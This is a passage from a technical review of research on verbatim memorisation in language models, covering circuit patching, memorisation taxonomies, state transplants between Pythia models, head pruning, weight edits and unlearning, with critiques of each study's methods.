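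The work by Du and colleagues suggests how missing components and differences between kinds of text could both contribute to the poor transfer. Suppose recitation needs a general component shared by all kinds of text, plus others that vary by kind. Removing the shared component would stop recitation everywhere, but restoring it alone would not bring recitation back on any kind of text, including Wikipedia. A circuit that also included the Wikipedia-specific components would restore more recitation on Wikipedia than elsewhere, as the 141 edges do.

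*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry. When sums were written in words, models that did not engage their circuit for the same sums in numerals almost always failed, but engaging it did not guarantee success. Although this is a correlation across problems and models rather than a patching result, it is consistent with a shared component that is necessary but not sufficient.

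The two memorisation circuits differ in size, but they also come from different data and different loss functions. Adding edges in order from a single ranking would show the effect of size alone.

### The identity of the last token

The 14 edges may also just carry the identity of the last token, which is the only difference between the prompts in each pair. A patch that turns "Pakistani field" into "Pakistani politician" will favour "who" over "hockey" whether or not the model has memorised the biography.

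This would explain why removal transfers so well, since the model needs the identity of the last token in code and emails as much as in Wikipedia. It could also explain the partial restorations. If some components receive "field" while others still receive "politician", the model has inconsistent information, and neither "hockey" nor "who" may be the top prediction. After restoring 14 edges on web pages, at least 68% of the top predictions were neither of the two tokens.

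This explanation also fits the circuit's poor results on the decision data, because the prompts there differ throughout. But it applies equally to both directions, so it does not predict the difference on emails. Even if a damaged model falls back on stock phrases, and the diverging token in emails is often one of them, that does not seem enough to explain the difference. Restoring 14 edges should then also have left the diverging token in first place fairly often, but it came first in only 14.8% of cases, fewer than in the clean run.

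### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

The collections may also differ in what the model has memorised from them. The categories that Prashanth and colleagues introduced separate three ways of reproducing a training text exactly:

| Category | Rule | Typical text |
|---|---|---|
| Recitation | At least six copies in the training data | Software licences, Bible passages, standard HTML and JavaScript |
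| Reconstruction | A short repeating sequence, or numbers that count upwards | "Go Go Go", "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2", chapter lists |
| Recollection | Neither of these | Legal and religious texts in unusual versions, code with irregular patterns |

The threshold of six copies comes from the data. Perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text) separated memorised from unmemorised text well for rare sequences. The separation was greatest at six copies and nearly disappeared for heavily duplicated sequences.

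Prashanth and colleagues applied the rules to every sequence from the Pile that the Pythia models, which were trained on it, could continue exactly for 32 tokens after a 32-token prompt. Recitation always made up the majority. Recollection grew from 4.5% of memorised sequences in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.3% in the 12-billion-parameter model. The share of reconstruction barely changed with model size, so even the smallest models could continue simple patterns. Code was more likely than ordinary language to be classed as reconstruction.

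Emails probably contain a different mixture of memorised text again. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B on a million sequences from each of several collections. They then counted the sequences that the model could reproduce for 50 tokens but could not reproduce before. The rates were 4.59% for Enron emails, 2.56% for code and 0.015% for web text. In two other models, an email's compressibility and number of copies alone predicted quite accurately whether the model would memorise it. The researchers infer that memorisation in emails is largely due to duplicated and templated text.

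Borkar and colleagues also report that a classifier trained on one collection could predict which sequences the model would memorise in another. It used features such as how unlikely a sequence is under the original model and how much a single training step improves the model's prediction of it. Models thus seem to memorise under similar conditions across collections, even if the resulting mixtures differ. This does not show that the model uses the same edges to reproduce text from different collections.

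There is evidence from training that the categories differ inside the model. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) calculated how much each update to Pythia's parameters helped or harmed its prediction of particular sequences. Updates from the rest of the training data tended to undo what the model had learned about recited sequences, which may be why these need many repetitions. Such updates did little harm to recollected sequences. The study covered 32 sequences of each type and excluded code and repeating text. The lower layers were the most involved in memorising both types, so different training histories need not mean different circuits.

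The mix of Wikipedia passages also matters, because the circuits come from them. Most of the example passages that Lasy and colleagues print are formulaic biographies of athletes. A circuit found on such text may mainly fill in a template, such as "is a Polish weightlifter. He competed in". If so, it might well help less with a web page or an email.

### Apparent memorisation after a single exposure

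Recollection is the category that seems closest to pure storage, because the model has seen the text only a few times. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, looked more closely at such cases. In a sample from the Pile, 94% of the sequences that Pythia 6.9B had memorised occurred at least once in every five million training examples. The researchers read the other 6% and sorted them by hand:

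| Type | Share | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | Standard text whose variable parts are usually in the prompt |
| Variation | 21% | Frequent text with different spacing, punctuation or wording |
| Induction | 17% | Repetitions and ordered number sequences |
| Composition | 8% | Frequent patterns combined according to a rule that the prompt makes clear |

These percentages describe only the rare sequences, not all memorised text. In each case, the model only appeared to have memorised the text from a single exposure. Either the string search had missed near-copies elsewhere in the training data, or the model could already produce the text before first encountering it.

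Huang and colleagues then tested single exposure directly. They continued training partly trained Pythia models for 200 steps, with a new 256-token text inserted once into the training data. With 128 sequences in each batch, the 6.9-billion-parameter model at its best reproduced 12 tokens of the text on average, and about 5 if the researchers had shuffled the tokens beforehand. Smaller batches gave longer matches, but the original training used 1,024 sequences per batch, which would further reduce the effect of a single text. A model of this size is therefore very unlikely to memorise an arbitrary 50-token passage from one exposure.

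The two taxonomies disagree somewhat about variants of a text. Huang and colleagues treat a slightly altered licence as a frequent text that the search undercounted. Prashanth and colleagues found no support for a related possibility, that recollected sequences are common strings split into unusual tokens. Rare sequences with many similar texts in the training data were no more likely to be memorised than others, and sometimes less likely. The researchers suspect instead that the model learns the small differences between versions.

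### How induction can pass for stored memory

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, list strings that Pythia-1B had supposedly memorised. One comes from a patent and repeats the phrase "is the determined cDNA sequence for clone", each time with the next number. If the prompt contains a few complete lines, an induction head can copy nearly all the words of the next line from an earlier one, such as "cDNA" after "determined". The model then only has to count upwards to get the numbers.

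The result matches the training data exactly and would receive a memorisation score of 1, even though the model could have produced it without having seen the patent.

Patching can also misidentify copying as memorisation. Suppose the clean prompt ends in "determined" and the corrupted one in "partial", which does not occur earlier. In the clean run, the induction head finds an earlier "determined" and copies the "cDNA" that follows it. Noising the edge that carries the last token's identity to the head replaces "determined" with "partial", which has no earlier match, so the copying stops. Denoising that edge restores "determined", and the copying may resume. The edge would pass both tests of a memorisation circuit, although the model copied the answer from the prompt.

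To estimate how common such strings are, Ghosh and colleagues gave 10,000 of Pythia-1B's memorised strings to OLMo-1B, a model trained on a different collection. OLMo reproduced 52% of them with at least 90% accuracy, and in 39% of cases it did at least as well as Pythia. They conclude that these strings are predictable from context, which is probably too strong because the two collections can contain the same famous texts. Both models completed a passage from the Acts of the Apostles perfectly, and OLMo probably could not have done so without having seen it. The 52% therefore includes both strings that any good model can work out and strings that both models have memorised.

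To filter out copying, Huang and colleagues excluded any prompt that already contained the first eight tokens of the continuation. This removes plain repetition, but a counting sequence can still pass the filter if those eight tokens include a number that changes.

The test that Cooper and colleagues propose covers copying and predictability together. It compares a passage with $N$ texts from the same kind of source that the model has never seen, using the probability the model gives to each continuation as its score:

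$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of unseen texts that score at least as high}}{N+1}$$

If 4 of 999 unseen emails score as high as a memorised one, $\hat{p}$ is 5/1000 = 0.005, and predictability alone is unlikely to explain the memorised email's score. The unseen texts must come from a similar source, since a formulaic email is easier to predict than a typical web page. Applying the test separately to each collection would remove most passages that the model can complete without memorisation. For old company emails, though, it may be hard to find similar texts that are certain to be absent from the training data.

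### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The existing data already show that unlike quantities account for most of the gap on code and web pages. The other explanations overlap, and more than one may be true. Each predicts a different result if researchers vary one feature of the experiment while recording both tokens in both directions:

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
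|---|---|---|
| Domain-specific triggers | Find a circuit on each collection and apply it to all four | At every size short of the full model, native circuits restore much more than foreign ones |
| General disruption | Remove the Wikipedia circuit while the model predicts unmemorised text | The model's top predictions change as often as on memorised text |
| Missing parts | Add edges one group at a time from a single Wikipedia ranking | Restoration keeps improving on every collection and catches up with native circuits |
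| Last-token identity | Use unmemorised prompts that differ only in their last token | Removal and restoration work as well as on memorised text |
| Different mixtures | Sort the passages by category and compare like with like | Recited emails behave like recited Wikipedia passages |

The test with unmemorised prompts is probably the most urgent, because it needs no new circuits and its result could undermine the other tests. If the 14 edges have the same effect on text outside the model's training data, their effect on emails and web pages is weak evidence about memorisation. Researchers would also need to check whether the patch produces the other prompt's prediction or only displaces the current one, to distinguish general disruption from an effect of last-token identity.

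To compare mixtures, researchers could use the model's own activity to suggest categories. Rai and colleagues grouped prompts by which edges mattered for each one, then searched for a circuit in each group. This grouping completely separated different tasks. Within a task, it mostly separated pairs of versions whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. For the other pairs, the circuits found in these groups differed from one another no more consistently than circuits from random groups. Applying the method to memorised passages from all four collections could show whether they divide by source, by category or not at all.

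## Moving memorised states into a model that never saw the text

In the experiments by Lasy and colleagues, the model that receives the patch has memorised the passage, so a successful restoration may only steer it back to text already stored in its weights. In 2024, Huang and colleagues ran a harder test, copying internal states from a model that had memorised a passage into a nearly identical model that had never seen it. The second model could often produce the next memorised token, but almost never the next four.

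### Two models from one checkpoint

Huang and colleagues took a checkpoint of Pythia, saved partway through training, and continued training it twice. The control model received the next stretch of the Pile in its original order. The treatment model received the same stretch, except that a new passage replaced the scheduled text at regular intervals, for instance once every 10,000 examples. The injected passages made up less than 0.04% of the data.

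The passages came from 100 documents that appeared after the Pile's cut-off date, including news reports, Wikipedia articles and code in new programming languages. None shared more than 50 consecutive characters with the Pile. The researchers also injected versions with the tokens in random order, which keep the vocabulary but lose the structure. Later checkpoints generally memorised longer stretches of the injected text, and they usually memorised the original passages better than the shuffled ones. This suggests a model stores text more easily if it can already predict some of it.

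The two models differ only in the injected text, so the control model behaves roughly as the treatment model would have without it. Patching within one model doesn't provide this comparison, because changing the prompt leaves the memory in the weights. With a control model, researchers can check whether a prediction such as "hockey" after "Pakistani field" depends on having seen the passage.

### Replacing the prompt's states

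Before the transplant, Huang and colleagues ran a removal test inside the treatment model. They gave it a prompt that triggers a memorised passage, together with the memorised tokens generated so far. For each prompt token in each layer, one at a time, they replaced the residual stream with the one from a random Pile text at the same place. If the next token changed, it depended on the state they had replaced.

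Let $p_l$ be the share of replacements at location $l$ that leave the memorised token unchanged. The dependency score of the $t$-th memorised token is

$$d_t = 1 - \min_l p_l$$

A score of 1 means that replacing a particular prompt state always changes the token, and a score of 0 means that no replacement ever does. The paper prints a maximum instead of a minimum, but this must be a slip. With a maximum, one irrelevant location would bring the score down to 0, but the paper correctly says that the first memorised token always scores 1.

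The share of tokens that depended on the prompt fell as the recitation went on. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?*, which describes the same work, illustrates this with the opening of the first Harry Potter book. When the prompt ends in "they were perfectly normal," the model continues with "thank you very much". The token "thank" depends on the prompt's mention of the Dursleys, but "much" depends only on "thank" and "very". In other passages, a closing bracket depended on the opening one, and an object on the verb before it. Where the text had no clear structure, tokens depended on more of the prompt, particularly its rarer words.

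The prompt can matter even when the score is low. Each replacement affects one state, so if two prompt tokens carry the same information, replacing only one of them changes nothing, as with the inputs of an OR gate. Tokens already generated can also carry that information. Some tokens don't need to be memorised, since most models would write "much" after "thank you very".

Many dependencies were still present in the middle layers, so Huang and colleagues conclude that abstract features, rather than particular words, trigger the recitation. But the residual stream in those layers can still carry the original token's identity, so the layer alone is weak evidence. Changing the wording tests the idea more directly. The largest Pythia model they used, with 6.9 billion parameters, still recited the line when the couple's street was changed to Oak Street, or when their name was changed to Slytherin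 and their house number to 21. When their name was changed to Kingsley and the address was kept, the model instead wrote that they were the proud parents of a baby boy.

In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained models to fill gaps in documents that included repeated book excerpts. The text after a gap was not enough for verbatim recall, which still relied heavily on the text before it.

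### The transplant

The transplant is a form of denoising, but the two runs differ in their weights rather than their prompts. In the clean run, the treatment model reads the prompt, and in the corrupted run, the control model reads it. Huang and colleagues copied the treatment model's states into the control model at all prompt positions, one layer at a time, and let the control model continue.

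The researchers used the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and about 2,000 tokens from 120 memorised sequences, some of them shuffled. They excluded the roughly 25% of tokens that the control model predicted correctly without a patch. For the rest, they counted how often the control model's first one, two or four tokens matched the memorised text.

Copying the residual stream after the last layer produced the first memorised token in 85% of cases. This is a check on the method rather than a finding about memory, because the same patch always succeeds within a single model. The two models' states are therefore mostly interchangeable, which is plausible because the models started from the same weights and saw almost the same data.

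By four tokens, success had fallen to nearly zero at every layer. At the last layer, this follows from the design. Later positions read the prompt through the inputs to each layer, and none of them reads the output of the last one. The patch can therefore affect only the first new token, and the control model has to predict the others unaided. If it can do so for a quarter of tokens, and these are scattered at random, the expected rate for four in a row is

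$$0.85 \times 0.25^3 \approx 1.3\%$$

If the researchers also excluded the easy tokens at later positions, the expected rate is zero. The result is more informative in earlier layers, because the control model can keep using the patched prompt states as it generates.

### How much of the computation the control model can supply

Huang and colleagues also measured how far the control model's own components could do the work of the treatment model's. For the MLP in layer $i$, they compared three patches:

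| Patch | States copied from the treatment model | Source of the MLP output |
|---|---|---|
| None | Residual stream before the layer, and the attention output | Control weights, control input |
| In | The same, plus the MLP input | Control weights, treatment input |
| Out | The same, plus the MLP output | Treatment weights, treatment input |

If $p_{\text{none}}$, $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the shares of cases in which each patch yields the memorised token, the reuse ratio is

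$$R = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}}$$

For example, success rates of 10%, 40% and 60% give $R = 30/50 = 60\%$. The control MLP would achieve 60% of the treatment MLP's gain over the 10% rate, even though it was never trained on the passage. The researchers calculated $R$ for attention in the same way.

The ratio exceeded 50% in most layers. It was only about 30% for the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and for attention in layers 1 and 4 (counting from 0). These components therefore probably store some of the memorised text. Stoehr and colleagues, using gradients, had also found the lower layers important. Huang and colleagues conclude that recitation mostly reuses ordinary language processing and is hard to isolate from it.

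That conclusion is slightly stronger than the ratio supports, because the ratio covers only the first token and is measured by replacing one component at a time. If training had stored a passage through small changes in every layer, each control component would still perform most of its layer's function, and $R$ would be high in every layer. A high ratio therefore shows that no single layer holds most of the memory, but the layers together could still hold much that the control model lacks.

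A training experiment gives more direct evidence about the weights. When Huang and colleagues froze the attention heads and trained only the MLPs, the model still memorised about 40 tokens on average, about 80% of what it memorised with all weights trainable. This worked when the passage appeared once every 10,000 examples, but not when it appeared once every 50,000. The MLPs also contain twice as many weights as the attention heads, so part of their advantage may be due to their greater capacity.

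### Text that a control model can predict

The control model's unaided 25% is for single tokens. Later studies retrained models without particular texts and measured whole continuations. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected sequences that a model could continue exactly for 25 tokens, deleted them from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. When the researchers also deleted text that partly overlapped with the sequences, the retrained model completed about 1%. Most of the 40% therefore came from near-copies and shorter fragments, though some sequences, such as counting, were predictable anyway.

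*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the exact deletion with 1,000 sequences and a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The model completed 74.4% of the sequences. Many of the memorised texts were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in many variants. By contrast, *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that models completed almost none of its fictional texts before training on them.

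A control model is thus only as reliable as the filtering of its training data. The passages that Huang and colleagues injected were new and had little overlap with the Pile, so near-copies probably explain few of the tokens that their control model predicted. Athletes' biographies like those used by Lasy and colleagues would be harder to remove, because deleting one Polish weightlifter's biography would leave the same template in hundreds of others.

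*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides larger pairs of models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Each pair has a standard version and a version with book passages, biographies, chats and test questions inserted into its training data, each repeated a randomly assigned number of times from 0 to 256. A transplant between the two versions could show whether the results hold in larger models and whether they differ between kinds of text. But the insertions were spread throughout pretraining, so the two versions' internal states may have drifted further apart than those of the two Pythia models. Anyone attempting the transplant would first have to repeat the last-layer check.

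Inserting text into a model's training data does not always produce a memory to transplant. The training data for Apertus, a family of open models, included book excerpts inserted up to 128 times, but neither the 8-billion- nor the 70-billion-parameter version recited them. *Apertus* (2025) attributes this to a training loss that skips some tokens.

### Spread-out memory or incomplete patches

Huang and colleagues think the transplant fails after a token or two because the memory is spread over many states, so no patch to a single layer or component captures enough of it. The patches may also stop too early. They cover only the prompt, so the control model processes every new token without the treatment model's states. These explanations overlap, because the researchers also say that the generated tokens carry part of the memory. But a patch to one layer that also covered the new tokens could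 sustain the recitation only if the second explanation is right.

Later studies of other tasks show how much the choice of positions can matter. *Represented but misread* (2026) copied states in both directions between a base model and its fine-tuned version. In OLMo 2, the base model scored −0.12 on the behaviour in question and the fine-tuned model −0.50. Copying the fine-tuned model's states at the text positions left the base model's score between −0.17 and −0.05 at every layer tried. Copying the states at positions after the text, from layer 12 onwards, lowered the score to −0.50 or below. A researcher who patched only the text positions would have concluded that the difference could not be transferred.

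In Apertus, however, the text states carried part of the difference. Copying the states after the text lowered the base model's score to −0.48 at layer 12, overshooting the fine-tuned model's score of −0.04. A mixture of two models can therefore behave like neither, which is another possible reason for a failed transplant.

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) reports a case where the prompt positions matter most. Quirke disabled a head that Qwen2.5-7B uses to add and subtract clock times. Restoring the head's output at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% at the answer positions. But copying its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt did not specifically transfer addition. This raised the log probability of the addition answer by 1.21, while a control patch from a prompt with the same operation raised it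 by 1.34. A similar control would be useful for memorised text, such as patching in states from a treatment model that had memorised a different passage.

Weight transplants avoid some of these problems, because the receiving model computes new states from its own inputs. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on invented facts about which actors had starred together, then used the fine-tuned weights only at chosen token positions. Using them at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer nearly recovered the fine-tuned model's accuracy, while using them at all the other positions recovered almost none of it. They counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top five tokens, which is more lenient than an exact match.

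This supports the idea that the patches stop too early. As a model recites a passage, each token it generates becomes the last position before the next prediction, and Huang and colleagues patched none of these positions in the control model. The support is weaker for Pythia, the family they used, because the last position alone contributed much less in Pythia and GPT-2 XL than in Gemma and Llama 3.

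Moving weights can also help separate storage from transmission. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) moved both weights and activations from an instruction-tuned model into its base model. The weights that most helped recreate the internal state for following an instruction were in shallow layers, while heads in the middle layers mainly collected and routed the signal. This resembles the low reuse ratios in Pythia's early layers, although the task is different. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) moved just one attention head's mature weights into earlier checkpoints of three models, which closed 35% to 68% of the performance gap.

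To test the two explanations on memorised text, researchers could copy the treatment model's states at every new token as well as at the prompt, and score each token separately. Scoring runs of four would hide the answer, since a patch that worked for 50% of tokens throughout the passage would complete only about 6% of the runs. The explanations predict different results:

| Experiment | If the memory is spread over many states | If the original patches stop too early |
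|---|---|---|
| Patch one middle layer at all positions, old and new | Success per token stays low and rises only as the patch covers more layers | Success for later tokens is about as high as for the first |
| Move the weights of the few early components with low reuse ratios | The control model recites little | The control model may recite several tokens, since its new weights act at every position |

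Using the last layer in the first experiment would be uninformative, because copying its output at each new position also copies the treatment model's prediction. For now, the failure at four tokens is weak evidence that the memory is spread out. The reuse ratios are somewhat stronger evidence, at least against storage in a single layer.

The transplant also lacks a matching removal test. Huang and colleagues removed prompt states one at a time, using random text, but restored a whole layer at all prompt positions, using another model. The two results therefore cannot show how the patched states interact with the rest of the model. A matching test would copy the control model's states into the treatment model, at the same positions and layers as in the transplant. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) uses a similar design for facts, copying states from a model trained on consistent biographies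 into one trained on contradictory ones.

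## Pruning, weight edits and unlearning as tests of removal alone

Many studies of memorisation test only removal. Researchers switch off attention heads, set weights to zero or fine-tune the model to unlearn particular passages, then count how many passages it still recites. This measures how much recitation drops when part $C$ of the model is removed, $f(N) - f(N \setminus C)$, but not how much it recovers when $C$ is restored, so the interaction between $C$ and the rest of the model stays unknown. A large drop could mean that $C$ stored the text, that it helped to retrieve text stored elsewhere, or that it did something every prediction depends on.

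### Pruning attention heads

GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recites far less after losing most of its attention heads, as Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, found. They left the weights alone and gave each head $h$ a gate that multiplies its output by 1 or 0. Each gate has a setting $g_h$ between 0 and 1 and is open if the setting exceeds 0.5. They adjusted the settings to minimise

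$$\lambda \sum_h g_h + \max\big(0,\ L_{\text{pruned}} - L_{\text{full}} - \log r\big)$$

The first term rewards closing gates. The second penalises the pruned model if its loss exceeds the full model's by more than $\log r$. They set $r = 1$, so any increase counts. They chose one set of heads using WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and another using LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Memorised sequences played no part in either choice. The results for 32-token prompts and 32-token continuations were:

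| Heads removed (of 1,200) | How chosen | Memorised sequences left | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5,540 | WikiText perplexity 10.08, LAMBADA accuracy 61.3% |
| 729 | WikiText | 473 | WikiText perplexity 9.16 |
| 729 | At random | 330 | WikiText perplexity 146.82 |
| 558 | LAMBADA | 1,133 | LAMBADA accuracy 61.5% |
| 558 | At random | 330 | LAMBADA accuracy 20.1% |

At least one of the random counts is probably wrong. The paper gives the same counts for 729 and 558 random heads at all three prompt lengths (140, 330 and 910 sequences), although each is an average over five random selections. The random counts for the two Pythia models differ between the benchmarks, so they allow a safer comparison.

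In Pythia-2.8B, removing 396 heads chosen using WikiText left 2,875 of 20,000 memorised sequences intact, and removing 396 random heads left 4,326. With 50-token prompts and continuations, the figures were 4,770 and 4,661. Memorisation fell by more than three quarters whichever heads the researchers removed. The choice of heads did matter for ordinary text, where perplexity improved from 7.56 to 7.32 with the chosen heads removed and worsened to 18.30 with random ones removed. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) asks how strongly a successful edit supports the claim that a behaviour is located where researchers made the edit. Here the support is weak, because removing random heads reduced memorisation about as well.

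Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro infer that memorisation is distributed across the attention heads, since two different selections both suppress it. But in GPT-2 XL the selections contain 729 and 558 of the model's 1,200 heads, so they must share at least 87, and those might include the heads that matter for memorisation. In the Pythia models, the selections are small enough to have no heads in common, but the paper does not report how much they overlap.

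Exact matching also exaggerates the effect of pruning, because one wrong token counts as losing the whole sequence. After pruning with WikiText, GPT-2 XL still recited 8.5% of its 32-token sequences, which would require 92.6% accuracy per token if errors were independent. The same pruned model recited 5.6% of its sequences with 16-token prompts and continuations but 23% with 50-token ones, even though a longer continuation leaves more room for error. Apparently the model could still produce some of the text when given enough context. This comparison is only suggestive, because the sets of sequences differ and the Pythia models show no such trend.

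The drop in recitation doesn't measure only what the removed heads contributed, because pruning also changed how the surviving heads attended. Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention. On memorised text, the entropies of all 1,200 heads added up to 1,528 before pruning, while those of the 471 surviving heads alone added up to 1,664 afterwards. Entropy is never negative, so the survivors must have become less focused overall. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suggest that removing heads altered the inputs to later layers. Some recitation may therefore have stopped because the remaining heads no longer attended to the right tokens.

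The better perplexity does not prove that the model is unharmed either. The researchers tuned the gates on one part of a benchmark and tested the pruned model on another, so the model may simply have adapted to that kind of text. There is some evidence of a selective effect, since the gap between the two highest logits shrank from 7.68 to 3.86 on memorised sequences but only from 2.02 to 1.76 on others. However, the memorised sequences were much more predictable to begin with, and the researchers leave a comparison with equally predictable, unmemorised text to future work.

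### Zeroing one head or one weight in 50,000

Eichin and colleagues used the 32 recited and 32 recollected sequences from their training study to choose which weights to remove from Pythia-1B. They scored each weight by how much simulated updates to it reduced the loss on these sequences, then set the highest-scoring weights to zero in the final model.

Zeroing one weight in 50,000 stopped all exact recitation when scores were accumulated until late in training, but it took about ten times as many weights when scores came from only the first 2,000 steps. The smaller ablations changed the loss on unmemorised control text by less than 0.1. The researchers had to exclude the input embeddings because ablating them harmed performance on control text as much as on memorised text.

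This removal is far more precise than pruning hundreds of heads, but the researchers tested it on the same 64 sequences they had used to select the weights. The test doesn't show whether the model would lose other memorised passages too. If it did, the weights would more likely belong to a shared mechanism than to a store of those 64 sequences.

Zeroing a single attention head, head 0 in layer 0, had almost as large an effect. The model still reproduced 5 of the 32 recited sequences and 1 of the 32 recollected ones exactly. Loss on control text rose by about 0.25, raising perplexity by about 28%, so the head also matters for ordinary predictions. The true reduction in memorised sequences is slightly smaller, because 10–20% of those listed as memorised failed the exact-match test even before the ablation.

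A head in the first layer works directly on the token embeddings, and every later layer can use its output. It could help the model recognise a passage without storing any of it. Keeping only this head's output clean in a run where the model doesn't recite the passage would show how much of the recitation the head can restore, but Eichin and colleagues did not try this.

No single head had such an effect in the models with 1.4 billion or more parameters. The researchers suggest that larger models contain more copies of the mechanism. In that case, the heads would act like the inputs of an OR gate, and removing them one at a time would hide their importance. However, the search covered only three attention layers in each model, so it may have missed a head elsewhere.

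### Injecting a memory and deleting one

To find out whether removal can identify where a text is stored, researchers need some texts whose location they already know. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, created such texts. They took 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, after the models' training data ended, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they proceeded as follows:

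1. Pick a small random share of the MLP neurons.
2. Fine-tune only the weights through which these neurons write to the residual stream, until the model has memorised the sentence.
3. Ask a localisation method which neurons are responsible.
4. Calculate the share of the true neurons that it found.

The score is the recall, $|\Gamma \cap \hat\Gamma| / |\Gamma|$, where $\Gamma$ is the set of neurons whose weights changed and $\hat\Gamma$ is the set the method identifies.

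A second benchmark tested the same methods on passages that the models had memorised during pretraining. Because the true location of these memories is unknown, the test switched off the neurons each method had selected and measured how much of the passage the model forgot. The most successful method, Hard Concrete, comes from research on network pruning. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons it selected in Pythia-6.9B made the model forget 57.7% of a passage's tokens on average.

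The injected memories pass both the removal and restoration tests by construction, at least at the level of weights. Only the changed weights differ from the original model, so copying them into it creates the memory, and reversing the change removes it. The pretrained passages have only a removal test. The five methods ranked in the same order on both benchmarks, which is some evidence that methods good at finding stored text are also good at finding what to delete.

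However, deletion may find more than storage. Injection forces the text into a few MLP neurons, whereas pretraining can spread it over any of the weights. In the deletion benchmark, every method also damaged the model's memory of other passages, so the neurons it identified were not specific to the target. Some of them may belong to mechanisms that the model uses to recall many passages.

### Fine-tuning against memorised passages

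Stoehr and colleagues tried to make GPT-Neo-125m forget passages by changing its weights, using the objective

$$-\mathcal{L}(x^{M};\theta) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(x^{NM};\theta,\theta_0\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on a memorised passage $x^M$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the predictions on non-memorised passages $x^{NM}$ differ from those of the original weights $\theta_0$. Minimising the sum makes the memorised passage less likely while keeping predictions on the other passages close to the original ones.

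After ten steps, changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients had removed more of the memorised passages, and damaged the others less, than changing all the weights. Changing a random 0.1% did not work. In this experiment, unlike in the pruning study, the choice of weights affected forgetting itself.

They also tried to make the model replace each memorised continuation with the text it writes when one token of the prompt is different. This was harder than making it forget the original continuation. Changing weights shows the same contrast between suppression and promotion as two-way patching.

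Head 2 in layer 1, which stood out in the gradient analysis, attends mainly to rare words. Its attention to a token correlates at −0.97 with the token's frequency in the corpus. Stoehr and colleagues speculate that the model might use a passage's rare words as a signature to look up the rest. That would make the head part of retrieval, but the fine-tuning experiment doesn't test this, because the selected weights could lie anywhere in the model. Eichin and colleagues nevertheless describe the experiment as evidence that fine-tuning a single head can remove memorisation.

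### The trigger-and-storage hypothesis

Lasy and colleagues suggest that an easily disrupted trigger controls memorised text that is stored more robustly throughout the model. They propose this to reconcile their results with those of Stoehr and colleagues, who, by Lasy and colleagues' account, found memorised passages hard to change even when an intervention targeted the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients.

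The result was nearly the opposite, since changing those weights was the most effective way to remove the passages. The evidence that memorised text is more resistant comes from a different test, in which Stoehr and colleagues replaced single tokens in the prompt. They also call memorised text harder to unlearn, but they used the non-memorised passages only as controls in the fine-tuning and did not try to unlearn them for comparison. The supposed conflict is therefore weak support for a separate store.

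The hypothesis could still be right. If one small mechanism helps start many recitations, disabling it would stop many of them at once, as zeroing the layer-0 head did in Pythia-1B. But disabling a head that supports predictions in general would have the same effect, as would almost any damage large enough to introduce one wrong token.

The partial restorations in GPT-Neo-125m don't fit the hypothesis very well. The store is in the weights, which are the same in the clean and corrupted runs. If the circuit is the trigger and later components can recompute their outputs, restoring the circuit should start the recitation. Yet restoring the 141-edge circuit achieved only 66% of the possible promotion on Wikipedia. Corrupted activations elsewhere might prevent the model from reading the store. In that case, the circuit would be only part of the trigger, which would also need other components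 to work.

If an intervention only stops a particular prompt from triggering the stored text, another prompt should still be able to elicit it.

### Altered prompts after unlearning

Huang and colleagues tested this in GPT-Neo-125m with three methods of removing memorised passages. Each passage had a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation. Gradient ascent fine-tunes the whole model to increase its loss on the passage. Sparse fine-tuning changes only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. Neuron pruning switches off 0.1% of the neurons, using the method of Chang and colleagues.

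For each passage, the researchers then wrote about 1,000 altered prompts of two kinds. Some moved the boundaries of the prompt, either by adding up to 20 tokens of the continuation or by cutting tokens from the beginning. Others replaced a word with a similar one. The table gives the average number of tokens that matched the memorised text, using the most successful altered prompt for each passage:

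| Method | Original prompt | Moved boundaries | Similar words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

With the two fine-tuning methods, the share of passages the model could reproduce in full rose from 22% to 56%. A researcher who checked only the original prompts would therefore have missed more than half of the passages still extractable.

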